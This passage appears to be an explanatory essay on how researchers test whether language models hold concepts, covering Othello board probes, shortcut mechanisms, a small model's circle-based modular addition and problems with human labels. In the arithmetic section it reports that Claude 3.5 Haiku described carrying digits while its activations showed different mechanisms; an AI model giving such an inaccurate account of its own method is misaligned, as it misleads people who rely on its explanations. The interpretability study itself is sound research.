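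A model with state-of-the-world understanding connects features into facts, such as that Marie Curie was a physicist, and can track changes. The Othello model has this kind of understanding because it updates its record of the board after every move.

Principled understanding replaces many separate facts with a single rule that generates them. Of the three, it is the closest to what a concept test is meant to detect. Beckmann and Queloz illustrate it with a small model that first memorized the answers to sums and later learned a general method.

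One objection to this kind of argument is that a probe can find things in systems that nobody would credit with understanding. A researcher could locate jet streams in a climate simulation's data, for example, but the simulation doesn't understand jet streams. In reply, Beckmann and Queloz point out that simple linear probes can read the Othello board, that neighboring squares have neighboring representations, and that changing the model's record of the board changes its moves.

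The interventions are the strongest part of this reply. A model may not use information that can be read from it, and earlier researchers found a weaker version of the spatial pattern even in probes trained on random transformations of the moves. The interventions show that the Othello model represents the board and uses that representation. But altering the winds in a climate simulation would change its forecast too, so whether this amounts to understanding depends on whether a grasp of connections is enough.

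Beckmann and Queloz also find that models differ importantly from people in that they usually work on a problem with many mechanisms in parallel, ranging from memorized text and crude shortcuts to general rules. When Claude completes a sentence about which sport Michael Jordan plays, one process favors sports in general, while another connects Jordan with basketball. The Othello model also has simple rules for particular situations, and it seems to rely less on its record of the board near the end of a game.

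Both the concept and a shortcut may contribute to a right answer, which makes it harder to tell what the answer shows. The shortcut can also produce false negatives by overriding the concept. Researchers found a mechanism in language models that follows the logical form of an argument, but other mechanisms that respond to the content can override it. A model is therefore less likely to accept "All apples are vegetations, all vegetations are institutions, so some apples are institutions" than an equally valid argument with sensible premises. A tester who saw only the wrong answer might conclude that the model had no representation of valid inference.

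Beckmann and Queloz conclude that models deserve less trust than people whose knowledge rests on a few unifying principles. People use mental shortcuts too, but in their view people are better at noticing and overriding them. Their argument is a good reason not to treat finding one sound mechanism as proof that it controls all the model's answers. Much of the detailed evidence for general rules also comes from small models trained on a single task.

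### Right answers from an unexpected method

A model can add numbers by a very different method from the one people learn. The small model that Beckmann and Queloz discuss learned sums that wrap around at 113, as hours wrap around at 12. For example, 55 + 71 = 126, and subtracting 113 leaves 13. The model soon got all its training sums right but did poorly on new ones. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on new sums rose to nearly 100%.

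Researchers found that the model had learned to treat numbers as angles on a circle. It added two numbers a and b by combining their angles, then gave each possible answer c a score of roughly

score(c) = Σₖ cos(2πk(a + b − c) / 113)

The sum covers five values of k, each turning the circle at a different speed. For the correct answer, 13, the total a + b − c is 113, which makes a whole number of turns at every speed, so every cosine equals 1. With k = 1, the wrong answer 12 scores almost as well, at 0.998, but with k = 30 it would score −0.10. Only the correct answer scores well at all five speeds.

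The researchers also disabled parts of the network to check that this mechanism produced the answers. During training, the mechanism gradually replaced the memorized sums, helped by a penalty on large weights.

Large language models add ordinary numbers less tidily. When asked how it had added 36 and 59, Claude 3.5 Haiku described carrying digits, but its activations showed several mechanisms that together produced 95. One estimated the total at about 92, another computed that the answer ends in 5, and a third that it ends in 95.

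The small model's rotation method is a reusable rule that gives the right answer for almost any pair of numbers in its range, even if the rule is unfamiliar to people. A tester who equated addition with carrying would conclude that neither model has the concept, and would be wrong about the small one. That model's grasp of the subject is still much weaker than a person's, since it has never used a number to count anything.

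For Claude, the answer depends on which sums the mechanisms can handle. People also estimate a total and check its last digit, and for two-digit numbers that is enough if the estimate is close. For ten-digit numbers, the model would also need a way to get the middle digits right. A mechanism for last digits in base ten wouldn't work in base nine. That would fit GPT-4's much lower accuracy in base nine than in base ten, although the study that found this didn't look inside the model.

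A tester who knows the method a model uses can choose questions on which that method might fail. If the model still adds correctly when the numbers are longer or the base changes, an unusual method is no reason to say that it lacks the concept of addition. The method is still evidence against the claim that the model adds as people do.

### The need for human labels

People still have to decide what counts as an instance of a concept when they look for it inside a model. A probe learns from labeled examples, and someone has to name an autoencoder's features or compare them with existing labels. Cao and Wang avoided the usual annotation work by generating sentences from templates, so they knew the agent and the theme in advance. That wouldn't work for a concept such as naive cynicism, which even psychologists disagree about.

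Errors in the labels can make the search pick the wrong feature. Suppose annotators label 100 poems as haiku or not haiku, and mislabel six because they count "fire" as one syllable where the tester's rule counts two. A feature that follows the tester's rule perfectly will disagree with six labels, so it will look like a worse match than a feature that reproduces the annotators' mistake and agrees with all 100.

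Zhang and colleagues treat both a human concept and a feature as sets of examples, and measure the mismatch between them by the examples that belong to only one set. A mismatch defined this way isn't always a flaw in the model. A feature may pick out a consistent group of texts that people have no word for, and a researcher with a fixed list of human concepts would see that group as a mixture of unrelated things.

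Probes, interventions and autoencoders all require access to a model's activations, which the companies behind the strongest models don't make public. Outside testers can apply these methods to open models, but with closed models they usually have only the answers to study.
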